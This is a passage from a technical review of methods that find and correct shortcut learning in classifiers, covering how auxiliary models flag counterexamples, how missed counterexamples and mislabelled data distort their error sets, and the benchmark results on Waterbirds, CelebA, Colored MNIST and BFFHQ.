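CIFAR-10 has no planted shortcut and no group labels, so Pezeshki and colleagues looked at random images from the discovered groups. The planes that the twins classified correctly when held out were mostly against blue skies, and the deer were on green land. The misclassified planes and deer had less typical surroundings. This suggests that background colour is a shortcut, but unusual pictures may be difficult for other reasons. Pezeshki and colleagues did not count the backgrounds or test whether changing them would change a prediction.

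Alavi automates both the inspection and the missing test, using the same kind of search as on MultiNLI. A vision-language model first describes the images, and a language model uses the descriptions to propose possible shortcuts. The procedure then edits the images to add or remove each shortcut and measures how much the classifier's output changes. When given a library of exact edits for each benchmark, it selected the right ones and, on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, beat methods that use group labels. When it had to generate the edits itself, it still beat standard training on five of six benchmarks, but by less than with exact edits.

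### Memorised examples

Held-out scoring directly addresses memorisation. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) analyses memorisation in a simplified linear model. Each input has a core feature and a shortcut that the model learns faster, and it may also have random details unique to that example.

Without the random details, the model starts with the shortcut but must learn the core feature to fit the counterexamples, so it does well on new data. With enough random details, it can memorise the counterexamples and keep using the shortcut for everything else. As the dataset grows, training accuracy approaches 100% in both cases, so training errors don't show which model has memorised. On held-out examples, however, the memorising model follows the shortcut, so its errors are exactly the counterexamples.

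Bayat and colleagues also use XRM's held-out predictions for memorization-aware training. They adjust the twins' probabilities for how often each predicted class corresponds to each true class, then add the logarithms of the adjusted probabilities to the main model's logits during training, much as in a product of experts. When tuned with the discovered groups, the method averages 79.8% worst-group accuracy over the four datasets, slightly below the 80.4% for XRM with group DRO.

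Tuning with human groups instead raises the average to 81.8%, mainly because accuracy on CivilComments rises from 68.1% to 74.0%. Discovered groups also worked poorly for tuning standard training on this dataset. The two studies share several authors, so the second is not an independent check.

Held-out scoring doesn't catch counterexamples that a network gets right without having seen them, so XRM also changes labels. Pezeshki and colleagues report that both parts are essential but give no figures for this ablation, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

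Wrong labels can also cause held-out mistakes. CrossSplit, an earlier method for mislabelled data, similarly trains two networks on separate halves of the data, but treats a confident held-out mistake as a sign that the label is wrong. If a photograph of a landbird is wrongly labelled "waterbird", XRM's twins may well change the label to the correct one. But XRM's final rule compares their prediction with the original label, so it flags the photograph as a likely counterexample. Group DRO then trains on the photograph with the wrong label, as part of a small group that may receive extra weight.

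## Missed counterexamples: when the biased model learns them too

A biased auxiliary model can flag a counterexample only while it gets that example wrong. In most of the methods so far, the model also trains on the counterexamples, which pushes it to get them right. This is one reason the error set of Just Train Twice contained only about half of the counterexamples in Waterbirds.

A network can classify a counterexample correctly by memorising that image or by learning the intended feature, which also gives the right answer on counterexamples it has never seen. Held-out scoring deals only with memorisation, so Cross-Risk Minimization also changes labels.

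In Learning from Failure, a counterexample loses its high weight if the biased network learns it too. The counterexample in the earlier illustration had a weight of 0.77. If the biased network learns to give the image's correct label a probability of 0.95, the weight falls to about 0.05, less than that of the aligned image, and the counterexample then has almost no effect on the main network's training.

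### Removing counterexamples by majority vote

Nam and colleagues designed their special loss because they had found that ordinary training lets the biased network learn the counterexamples too. Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, showed that the loss only partly prevents this. Using data with 1% counterexamples, they compared a biased network trained with the loss to one trained directly on shortcut labels. The network trained with the loss did better on test images without the correlation, so it had learned some of the intended feature. It also gave counterexamples lower weights, which left the main network less accurate.

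Counterexamples act like wrong labels for a network that is supposed to learn the shortcut. BFFHQ, one of the benchmarks, contains real portraits labelled "young" or "old". In its training set, nearly all the young people are women and nearly all the old people are men. If a network is learning to separate women from men, the few men labelled "young" push it towards features that do indicate age.

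Lee and colleagues measured the damage by removing images from the biased network's training set while still training the main network on the full set. The table gives the main network's accuracy on test images without the correlation. In Dogs & Cats, the shortcut is the animal's colour.

| Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
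| 100% | 100% | 58.48% | 62.10% | 53.10% |
| 100% | 60% | 73.87% | 73.96% | 71.00% |
| 100% | 20% | 81.58% | 79.36% | 79.22% |
| 60% | 20% | 75.75% | 75.88% | 63.86% |
| 20% | 20% | 63.21% | 69.12% | 60.78% |

Removing four fifths of the counterexamples from the biased network's training data raised accuracy by 17 to 26 points. Removing four fifths of the aligned images as well eliminated most of that gain, because the network needs many aligned images to learn the shortcut well.

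This experiment required knowing which images conflict. To avoid needing that knowledge, Lee and colleagues train five biased networks for only 1,000 updates each, starting from different random weights. They keep an image if at least three of the five networks give its correct label a probability of at least 0.99. They then train a new biased network on the kept images and use it to score the whole dataset for Learning from Failure, so the network has not trained on the removed images when it scores them.

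The next table shows how well the vote worked when 1% of the training images were counterexamples. The fourth column is calculated from the group sizes. BAR is a rebuilt version of the action dataset with 14 counterexamples in its training set.

| Dataset | Aligned images kept | Conflicting images kept | Conflicting share of removed images | Learning from Failure | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
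| Colored MNIST | 99.96% | 1.42% | about 96% | 76.81% | 81.17% |
| BFFHQ | 92.22% | 24.37% | about 9% | 69.24% | 75.08% |
| Dogs & Cats | 88.60% | 9.50% | about 7% | 71.72% | 81.52% |
| BAR | 98.39% | 51.42% | about 19% | 70.16% | 73.36% |

On the three sets of photographs, most of the removed images actually follow the shortcut. Removing them does little harm here, since enough such images remain to train the biased network, but the removed images would make a poor list of suspected counterexamples.

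Several networks do better than one because a shortcut like gender has many visible signs. Maps of the image regions behind each prediction showed that one BFFHQ network relied mostly on the lips and another on the eyebrows. With one network, accuracy on Dogs & Cats was 76.98% and varied by 6.6 points between runs, compared with a variation of 1.1 points with five networks.

Using five networks doesn't help without the removal step. When Lee and colleagues kept every image and averaged the predictions of five biased networks, accuracy on Colored MNIST fell to 66.73%, ten points below the ordinary method. A stricter vote also did worse. It removed nearly all the counterexamples from BFFHQ but also 43% of the aligned images, and accuracy was 70.00%.

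All these results use the best test accuracy reached at any point in training. Someone with a new dataset and no unbiased test set could not identify that point.

### Averaging the scores over training

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias*, keep the counterexamples in the training set but try to stop the auxiliary model from learning them. They train two auxiliary networks side by side and call a network confident about an example if its probability for the correct label exceeds a threshold. What happens next depends on both networks:

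- If both are confident, the example probably follows the shortcut, and both train on it.
- If neither is confident, neither trains on it.
- If only one is confident, it may have memorised a counterexample, so it takes a training step in the opposite direction to unlearn it.

Zhao and colleagues call this peer-picking. An example's conflict score is 1 minus the probability that the networks assign to its correct label, averaged over both networks and every epoch. A counterexample that the networks learn late in training still keeps a high score because of the early epochs, so nobody has to choose when to stop.

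The scores were compared by average precision, which summarises precision over all possible cut-offs. Conflicting images make up about 2% of this version of Colored MNIST and 1% of this version of CelebA, so a random ordering would have an average precision of about 2% and 1% respectively.

| Score | Colored MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, end of training | 27.0% | 13.3% |
| Ordinary network, stopped early (Just Train Twice) | 45.6% | 47.9% |
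| Ordinary network, averaged over epochs | 53.8% | 46.5% |
| Special loss (Learning from Failure) | 37.0% | 27.8% |
| Special loss, averaged over epochs | 89.3% | 52.1% |
| One network trained only on confident examples, averaged | 95.0% | 61.5% |
| Two networks with peer-picking, averaged | 98.8% | 67.6% |

Averaging takes the least compute of these changes and accounts for much of the improvement. An ordinary network with averaged scores does about as well as one stopped early, and averaging more than doubles the average precision obtained with the special loss on Colored MNIST. The second network adds a few points, but going from two networks to four adds only 0.2.

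With a cut-off of 0.8, the full score has 77.7% precision and 65.2% recall on Waterbirds, and 79.1% precision and 50.0% recall on CelebA. Its precision is much higher than that of Just Train Twice, but Zhao and colleagues first balanced the classes in both datasets, so a rare class could not fill the list.

Recall on Colored MNIST was 70.0% when 5% of the images were counterexamples and 92.7% when only 0.5% were. This is consistent with contamination, because more counterexamples give the auxiliary networks more opportunity to learn the digits.

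Zhao and colleagues also tested how much missed counterexamples matter, using lists of flagged examples with similar precision but different recall. When training the main model, they reduced the weight of all unflagged examples until these contributed about as much as the flagged ones. On Colored MNIST, the early-stopping score found 2.2% of the counterexamples, and the main model reached 58.9% accuracy, below the 73.6% from standard training. Peer-picking found 84.8%, and the main model reached 89.5% accuracy. An incomplete list can therefore be worse than no list, probably because the missed counterexamples lose weight along with the aligned examples.

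Missing counterexamples did less harm on CelebA. The early-stopping score found 20.6% of them and reached 86.2%, while peer-picking found 50.0% and reached 89.1%. Standard training reached 77.4%.

The confidence threshold is the main setting to choose. A low threshold lets counterexamples into training, while a high one excludes the harder aligned examples, which then get high conflict scores. Zhao and colleagues used 0.5 for Colored MNIST, 0.1 for Corrupted CIFAR-10 and 0.9 for the two-class datasets. Results on Colored MNIST changed little near the chosen value, but a new dataset would need its own threshold.

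### Training on generated images

*Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025) trains the auxiliary model only on generated images, so it cannot memorise the real ones. The images come from a diffusion model, which takes a class label and produces an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. If 95% of the waterbirds in the diffusion model's training data are on water, most of the waterbirds it generates will be too. The auxiliary model, an ordinary classifier, trains on about 1,000 generated images per class and then scores the real images.

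A setting called guidance strength, *w*, can exaggerate what is typical of a class. At each step, the diffusion model estimates the noise once with the class label *y* and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

$$\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon(x,y)-w\,\epsilon(x)$$

With *w* = 0 the model imitates the class, and larger values push the image towards whatever distinguishes that class from the others. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.85% with *w* = 0 and 90.81% with *w* = 1, so the method works fairly well even without exaggeration.

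The diffusion model also trains on the counterexamples and may generate images that break the shortcut. The generated waterbird images still show birds, so the classifier could learn to recognise the bird as well as the water. The method rules out memorisation but still relies on the classifier preferring the shortcut.

Ciranni and colleagues use the classifier in two ways. The first flags a real image if the classifier gets it wrong with a loss more than three standard deviations above the average, then trains the main model with group DRO. The second puts the classifier in place of the biased network in Learning from Failure. They tested both mostly on real photographs:

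| Test | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Flags and group DRO | Learning from Failure with the new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 62.60% | 78.00% | 90.81% | 91.56% |
| BFFHQ, conflicting images | 60.13% | 62.97% | 74.67% | 70.93% |
| BAR | 51.85% | 62.98% | 70.40% | 72.81% |
| ImageNet-A | 30.30% | – | 39.80% | 37.53% |

On Waterbirds, this matches the 91.40% that group DRO reaches with human labels. ImageNet-A is the most natural of the tests, since nobody selected its training images to create one particular shortcut. But its photographs are hard to classify for many reasons, so the gain there may not come from shortcuts alone.

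Ciranni and colleagues report that using the classifier's errors to separate aligned from conflicting training images is 89% accurate on Waterbirds and 96% accurate on BFFHQ. If this is ordinary accuracy, labeling every image as aligned would do better, at 95% and 99.5%. Then, even if the classifier flagged every counterexample, at most about 31% of the flagged images on Waterbirds and 11% on BFFHQ would be counterexamples. This would explain why the additional loss requirement helped on BFFHQ, where using all the errors gave only 71.40%.

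Ciranni and colleagues shrank BFFHQ's 19,200 images to 64 × 64 pixels, but training the diffusion model on them still took about 14 hours with one graphics processor. They also warn that image quality may suffer if the dataset is very small.

### A committee trained on different subsets

A simpler approach is to train each model on a random subset of the real examples, so that some predictions come from models that have not seen the example. *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee* (Kim, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) trains many auxiliary classifiers this way. According to Ciranni and colleagues, the more of these classifiers get an example wrong, the more weight it gets in the main model's training.

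The subsets are bootstrap samples, drawn with replacement. If a sample has as many draws as the dataset has examples, it leaves out any given example with a probability of about 37%. Suppose that each of 20 classifiers memorises every counterexample it trains on and fails on the others. About seven of them would then misclassify a given counterexample, while none would misclassify an easy aligned example, so memorisation weakens the signal but cannot remove it. But a classifier that has learned the intended feature is also right on counterexamples it has not seen, so a committee of such classifiers would fail to detect them.

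On ImageNet-A, Ciranni and colleagues list the committee at 35.97%, between standard training and their own method.

*Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) also uses a set of classifiers as the biased model. On a medical dataset with 99% aligned images, its method classified 81.20% of the conflicting test images correctly, compared with 4.93% for standard training, 19.54% for Just Train Twice and 64.38% for Learning from Failure. Its accuracy on the aligned images was 75.11%, compared with 99.03% for standard training. With 95% aligned images, Learning from Failure did better on the conflicting images, with 86.43% against 73.64%.

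### Weak and uncommon shortcuts

So far, nearly every training image has either followed the shortcut or broken it, and at least 95% have usually followed it. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, asked whether real datasets look like this. They measure a shortcut's strength, or magnitude, separately for each value *a* of the shortcut feature, such as "water" or "land". It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the labels in the whole dataset and the labels among examples with that value:

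$$\rho_a=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y),\,P(y\mid a)\big)$$

Prevalence is the share of examples whose value exceeds some threshold in magnitude. In Waterbirds, the magnitude is about 0.43 for land and 0.96 for water. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 1.

At the same threshold, Kuang and colleagues found a much lower prevalence in two real datasets, 0.08 in COCO and 0.15 in COMPAS. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which skateboards appear more often with men. COMPAS contains risk scores for criminal defendants, and the shortcut is race.

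They also prove that high prevalence needs special conditions when the label and the shortcut each have two values. Both shortcut values can predict the label strongly only if the two features are about equally common. Suppose half the people in a dataset are men, 10% of the people have a skateboard, and 90% of the skateboarders are men. Only 18% of the men have a skateboard, so "no skateboard" is still the best guess for everyone. The magnitudes are about 0.03 for men and 0.08 for women, and the prevalence is zero.

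Kuang and colleagues note that some real data does follow the pattern of the benchmarks, such as heavy makeup and gender in CelebA. They measured only one pair of features in each dataset, so an example that one shortcut doesn't apply to may still follow another.

When a shortcut has low prevalence, some examples neither follow nor break it. Kuang and colleagues call these examples bias-neutral, and the MultiNLI pairs without a negation come close to fitting that description. When most examples are neutral, the auxiliary model can fit them only by learning the intended feature, so it also gets many counterexamples right. The neutral examples also receive low weights because the auxiliary model finds them easy, and the main model loses much of its best training data.

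Kuang and colleagues tested this with four versions of Colored MNIST. The table gives average accuracy on a balanced test set.

| Shortcut in the training data | Standard training | Learning from Failure | With the five-network vote | With the digit destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every colour, right 98% of the time | 53.38% | 64.59% | 67.57% | 68.00% |
| Every colour, right 50% of the time | 91.73% | 69.74% | 83.53% | 91.15% |
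| One colour only, right 98% of the time | 89.82% | 63.35% | 82.33% | 89.12% |
| None | 94.14% | 70.19% | 84.14% | 93.18% |

Learning from Failure helps only in the first case and lowers performance by more than 20 points in each of the others. The vote by Lee and colleagues recovers over half of this loss, but the main network still performs well below standard training. The shortcut is still fairly strong in the second version, with a magnitude of about 0.37 per colour, so the method fails long before the shortcut becomes negligible.

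The remedy in the last column changes the auxiliary model's input so that the model can't learn the intended feature. Kuang and colleagues shuffle patches of each image, which destroys shapes but leaves colours. The main model still trains on intact images. When the shortcut is weak or absent, shuffling mostly prevents harm and does not improve average accuracy. With one biased colour, however, accuracy on the conflicting images was 90.54%, against 85.25% with standard training.

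Someone has to know the intended feature and how to destroy it without destroying the shortcut. This is easier than knowing the shortcut, but the result can depend on how the feature is destroyed. On a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 with one biased type of damage, shuffling patches of 8 × 8 pixels raised the accuracy of Learning from Failure from 54.15% to 63.06%, while patches half or twice as wide left accuracy close to 54.15%. Standard training was more accurate than all of these, at 65.05%.

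Kuang and colleagues also combined the remedy with Just Train Twice on existing datasets. They shuffled the words in MultiNLI and CivilComments, and turned the CelebA photographs grey because the task is to recognise hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 59.49% to 65.90% on CivilComments and from 73.13% to 81.63% on CelebA. On MultiNLI it rose from 73.02% to 75.73%, still slightly below the 76.41% of standard training. Some of these changes remove only part of the information needed for the task. An insult is still recognisable in a shuffled comment, and blond hair still looks light in a grey photograph.

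### Requirements and costs

| Repair | What someone must choose or know | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A confidence threshold (0.99 worked on all four datasets) | 5,000 updates on top of 50,000 |
| Peer-picking and averaging | A confidence threshold for each dataset | A second auxiliary network, and scoring after every epoch |
| Committee | The number of classifiers and the size of the subsets | Many auxiliary classifiers |
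| Generated images | Enough images to train a diffusion model | Hours of training |
| Destroying the intended feature | What the feature is, and a change to the input that removes it | Almost none |

Only the last repair uses knowledge of the task. The others leave the intended feature in the auxiliary model's input and rely on the shortcut being easier to learn and common enough to dominate training.

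Since nobody knows in advance whether a new dataset has a strong shortcut, a repair should also do little harm when there is none. The vote lost ten points on a version of Colored MNIST with no shortcut. Ciranni and colleagues ran their method on ordinary CIFAR-10 and got 84.16% accuracy, against 83.26% for standard training. However, they used group DRO instead of the weights from Learning from Failure.

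The closest thing to a direct comparison is on BFFHQ with 0.5% counterexamples, which Lee and colleagues and Ciranni and colleagues both used. With the weights of Learning from Failure, the vote raised accuracy on conflicting images by 11.7 points over standard training, and the classifier trained on generated images raised it by 10.8. The two studies differ in their baselines and their rules for choosing the final model, but the 14 hours of diffusion training brought no visible advantage over the vote, which lengthens training by a tenth.

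## False alarms: mislabelled, rare and difficult examples

Even if the repairs in the last section made the auxiliary model follow the shortcut perfectly, it would still raise false alarms, because an error means only that the prediction differs from the recorded label. The example may belong to a rare class, as many did in the Waterbirds error set of Just Train Twice. It may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, or its label may be wrong.

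Wrong labels do the most damage, because giving them extra weight teaches the main model wrong answers. They are also common. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that up to 40% of the labels in some human-annotated image datasets are wrong. Even Waterbirds contains some mislabelled birds.

### How wrong labels fill an error set

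Suppose a two-class dataset has 10,000 examples, 200 of which conflict with the shortcut, and the auxiliary model always follows the shortcut. If all the labels are correct, the model's errors are exactly those 200 examples.

Now suppose that 3% of the labels are wrong, at random. The model errs on 294 of the 9,800 aligned examples, because their labels no longer match the shortcut. It also errs on 194 of the 200 conflicting examples; the wrong labels on the other six happen to match the shortcut.

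| Wrong labels | Aligned examples flagged | Conflicting examples flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| 2% | 196 | 196 | 50% | 98% |
| 3% | 294 | 194 | 40% | 97% |
| 10% | 980 | 180 | 16% | 90% |

If *c* is the share of conflicting examples and η the share of wrong labels, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{c(1-\eta)}{c(1-\eta)+(1-c)\eta}$$

If a dataset has as many mislabelled examples as examples that conflict with the shortcut, each group makes up half of the examples the biased model gets wrong, and precision is 50%. Conflicting examples are often only 1% to 5% of a dataset, so a few wrong labels in every hundred are enough to cause this. Recall hardly changes, so a method can find nearly all the conflicting examples and still produce a list that is mostly mislabelled.

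A better auxiliary model of the same kind wouldn't help. A waterbird on land and a landbird on land mislabelled "waterbird" have the same label and background, and differ only in the bird. A score that depends only on the label and the shortcut would be the same for both, so any remedy has to use some information about the intended feature.

### Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure with wrong labels

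Oh and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the Waterbirds and CelebA training sets. They proposed the entropy method as a remedy. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and method | No added noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% | 71.0% | 72.6% | 66.0% |
| Waterbirds, Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
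| Waterbirds, entropy | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.0% | 48.5% |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% | 8.0% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| CelebA, Just Train Twice | 82.2% | 74.8% | 24.5% | 15.1% |
| CelebA, entropy | 82.6% | 79.7% | 81.1% | 77.8% |

Standard training lost at most six points, so most of the damage comes from the extra weight on wrong labels. Learning from Failure held up on Waterbirds, but it had gained little there.

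The average accuracy of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds fell from 86.5% to 10.7% at 30% label noise, far below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes. This may be because the main model sees the flagged examples more often, which gives wrong labels too much weight. In the worked example with 10% wrong labels, all 980 aligned examples with wrong labels are flagged, and none of the 8,820 with correct labels are. If the main model sees each flagged example λ times, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones among the aligned examples once λ is above 9. Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 on Waterbirds.

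Among the conflicting examples, the flagged ones are those with correct labels, so the extra weight helps there. A main model that can't memorise individual examples then does best by always predicting the opposite of the shortcut's answer. On images distributed like the Waterbirds training set, such a model would be right about 5% of the time. The actual collapse came between 10% and 20% noise, a higher level than in this calculation, perhaps because the first network doesn't follow the background exactly.

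### Correcting labels by their neighbours

Group labels from human annotators can be wrong too, and the same arithmetic applies. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, studied errors in the labels for the shortcut feature, such as the background. If 5% of the examples conflict with the shortcut and 5% of the background labels are wrong, half of the examples marked as conflicting follow the shortcut.

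Their method, Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), avoids these annotations. It trains a linear classifier on a network's internal features, with a penalty that lets it use only a few of them, and treats the examples this classifier gets wrong as counterexamples. On several datasets, RAD did better than methods that used group labels with 5% noise. These results don't show how well RAD handles errors in the class labels, which it does use.

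In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), the same group tested those methods and SELF, which retrains a network's last layer on the errors with the highest loss. They point out that an auxiliary model that resists wrong labels doesn't solve the problem. When such a model gives the correct answer for a mislabelled example, the answer disagrees with the label, so the example still ends up in the error set.

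Their remedy is to correct the labels before running RAD. Each example takes the majority label of its nearest neighbours in the network's internal feature space. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated the test without assuming that the network had first trained on clean labels. The first four rows below come from the 2024 study and the others from the 2026 one. All figures are worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

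| Method | Noisy labels in | None | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SELF | Retraining data only | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| RAD | Retraining data only | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| Neighbour vote, then RAD | Retraining data only | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| Reweighting by true groups | Retraining data only | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| Automatic Feature Reweighting | All training data | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
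| Group DRO | All training data | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Neighbour vote, then RAD | All training data | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Comparison with a reference set | All training data | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

SELF collapses fastest, which makes sense because the misclassified examples with the highest loss are the most likely to have wrong labels. Group DRO also gets worse even though it has group labels, so knowing the groups doesn't protect a method that concentrates on high losses.

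The neighbour vote in the 2024 study also benefited from the retraining data, which was half of the Waterbirds validation set. In that set, the background does not predict the bird, and counterexamples are common. In ordinary biased data, a waterbird on land might have mostly landbirds as neighbours, and the vote would then change its correct label to landbird.

The vote also depends on the errors being spread out, because it confirms the errors wherever most of the labels in a neighbourhood are wrong. When Jo and colleagues put wrong labels only in the two conflicting groups of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with the vote fell from 88.1% at 10% noise in those groups to 7.5% at 60%, even though only about 3% of all the training labels were wrong at the higher level.

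### Comparing examples with a trusted set

The last row of the table is the method of Jo and colleagues, which doesn't use an auxiliary model's errors at all. It compares the training images with a reference set of correctly labelled validation images from the conflicting groups. Optimal transport gives the lowest total cost of turning one distribution into another, where the cost of moving an image depends on the distance between internal features. For each training image, the method calculates *f*, which measures how much extra weight on that image would raise the total cost. The image's training weight is then proportional to

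$$\exp(-f/\tau)$$

where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. The comparison takes place within each recorded class. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is therefore compared with real waterbirds on land, and gets a low weight because its features are far from theirs.

With 60% wrong labels in the conflicting groups, the method still reached 78.3% on Waterbirds and 84.8% on CelebA. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean, group-labelled set and reports only a slight drop in performance with up to 40% wrong labels in the remaining data. Its method gave nearly all the mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero.

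Both methods can protect a main model from a known shortcut, but they need a set of examples labelled for that shortcut. They therefore can't confirm that an error set has revealed a shortcut nobody knew about.

### Using uncertainty instead of error

Oh and colleagues flag examples on which the auxiliary model is uncertain, whatever their labels. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(x)=-\sum_{k}p_k(x)\log p_k(x)$$

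Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the model's probability for class *k*. The entropy is low for a mislabelled landbird on land, because the bird and the background still indicate the same class. It should be higher for a waterbird on land, where the two indicate different classes.

Oh and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear model, wrong labels are more common among the examples with the highest loss than in the whole dataset, but no more common among the most uncertain examples. This may not hold for a real network, which can memorise wrong labels or be overconfident. They therefore train the network with a loss that resists wrong labels, penalise overconfidence and average the network's predictions over several points in training.

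On Waterbirds with 30% wrong labels, up to 30% of the flagged images belonged to the conflicting groups. By the formula above, if a model followed the background exactly, only about 11% of its errors would belong to those groups.

However, entropy would not help if the model used only the background, because the model would be just as confident about a waterbird on land as about a landbird on land. The method works only if the model has partly learned to recognise the bird, which the repairs for missed counterexamples are meant to prevent.

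Oh and colleagues also tested naturally noisy data, on the task of predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein. On one dataset, the worst group's mean squared error was 0.86 with standard training. Repeating the examples with the highest loss raised it to 1.20, while repeating the most uncertain ones lowered it to 0.79. The drop to 0.79 is within the variation between runs, but the rise to 1.20 again suggests that the high-loss examples include many bad measurements.

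### Removing wrong labels first

Another option is to clean the dataset before looking for counterexamples. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested several existing label-cleaning methods on a biased dataset with almost 5,000 mislabelled images. Most of the methods removed nearly all of these, but they also removed valuable conflicting images, because both kinds are hard to learn. Giving the conflicting images 50 times the normal weight during cleaning kept them in the dataset, but that requires knowing which images they are.

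Ahn and Yun therefore reverse the order. They train a biased model on examples with low losses, draw examples in proportion to their entropy under that model, and only then train the main model with generalized cross entropy, which resists wrong labels. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test data when 10% of the training labels are wrong. For the face images, the task is to predict gender and the shortcut is age.

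| Dataset | Standard training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Entropy, then resistant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting | 39.24% | 29.87% | 63.24% | 91.81% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting | 25.43% | 24.51% | 23.75% | 26.05% |
| BAR | 54.37% | 53.62% | 55.67% | 62.30% |
| Faces (BFFHQ) | 71.38% | 54.35% | 70.18% | 75.24% |

Learning from Failure did worse than standard training on all four datasets. The entropy method did best on all four, but its gain on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was less than a point.

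### Telling difficulty from conflict

Correctly labelled examples can be hard to learn for several reasons. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) distinguish rare examples, which belong to a small subgroup, from complex ones, which need a more complicated rule or more data to learn. They train a network on half of the data, continue training it on the other half, and record when it starts to misclassify each example from the first half.

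The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it didn't forget complex ones. On CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, forgetting time identified the mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for learning time. Late learning was a better sign of rarity. In a dataset with subgroups of 32 to 500 images, learning time was strongly related to subgroup size, while forgetting time was not.

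But forgetting does not distinguish mislabelled examples from examples that conflict with a shortcut. When Maini and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from planes, it quickly forgot planes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. This is probably because the second half of the data contains many horses on green backgrounds, and training on them makes the network more likely to misclassify a plane on green. Few examples have this effect on a rare example whose features are unique to it.

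Researchers have also used other signals to separate conflicts from ordinary difficulty:

- Confidence of the error. This worked well for Sanh and colleagues, whose weak model's most confident errors mostly fitted a known shortcut. However, SELF's collapse shows that confident errors can also be mostly wrong labels.
- Agreement across models. A vote removes accidents of a single training run, but models that share a shortcut will all disagree with a wrong label. Most of the photographs that Lee and colleagues removed by vote actually followed the shortcut.
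- Grouping by a common feature. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* clustered heatmaps of the image regions behind each prediction, so that a person could label a whole cluster at once. The clustering struggled when the features were complex or the conflicting groups were very small.
- Human inspection. A person can see whether the bird matches its label. Maini and colleagues list ten film-review sentences that a network forgot early, and all ten turned out to have the wrong label.

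Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *Fine-Grained Class-Conditional Distribution Balancing for Debiased Learning*, group a biased model's errors by both recorded and predicted class. With ten classes, this gives 90 kinds of error instead of one. A shortcut that links two classes would concentrate errors in one of these kinds, while random wrong labels would spread them over all 90. But two classes that look alike would also concentrate errors in one kind, and with only two classes the grouping can't separate wrong labels from examples that break the shortcut.

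### Too much weight on flagged examples

False alarms with correct labels seem to do little harm if the weights are moderate. When Kumar rebalanced Waterbirds with flags that were mostly false alarms, test accuracy fell from 99.7% to 97.8% on landbirds on land, and from 93.6% to 93.5% on waterbirds on water. Rebalancing with true group labels lowered both slightly more. Just Train Twice uses much larger weights. In the experiment by Oh and colleagues, its average accuracy was 86.5% before they added any noise, compared with 96.9% for standard training.

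Zhao and Zhang argue that choosing the weight by trial and error can easily put too much emphasis on minority examples and harm the majority. They calculate it from the group sizes instead:

$$W_{ij}=\frac{q_i}{P_{ij}}$$

*P<sub>ij</sub>* is the share of class *j* that the biased model assigns to class *i*, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the whole dataset that it assigns to class *i*.

In the worked example with 10% wrong labels, suppose the classes and the shortcut values are evenly split. The model flags 11.6% of each class, so a flagged example gets a weight of 0.5/0.116 = 4.3 and an unflagged one 0.5/0.884 = 0.57. The ratio is 7.6, just below the 9 at which wrong labels would start to outweigh correct ones among the aligned examples. In this idealised case, the ratio stays below the corresponding limit at any noise level under 50%, because the model always flags more of the data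 than is mislabelled. But the margin is small, as correct labels have only about 54% of the aligned examples' total weight.

### Checks for an error set

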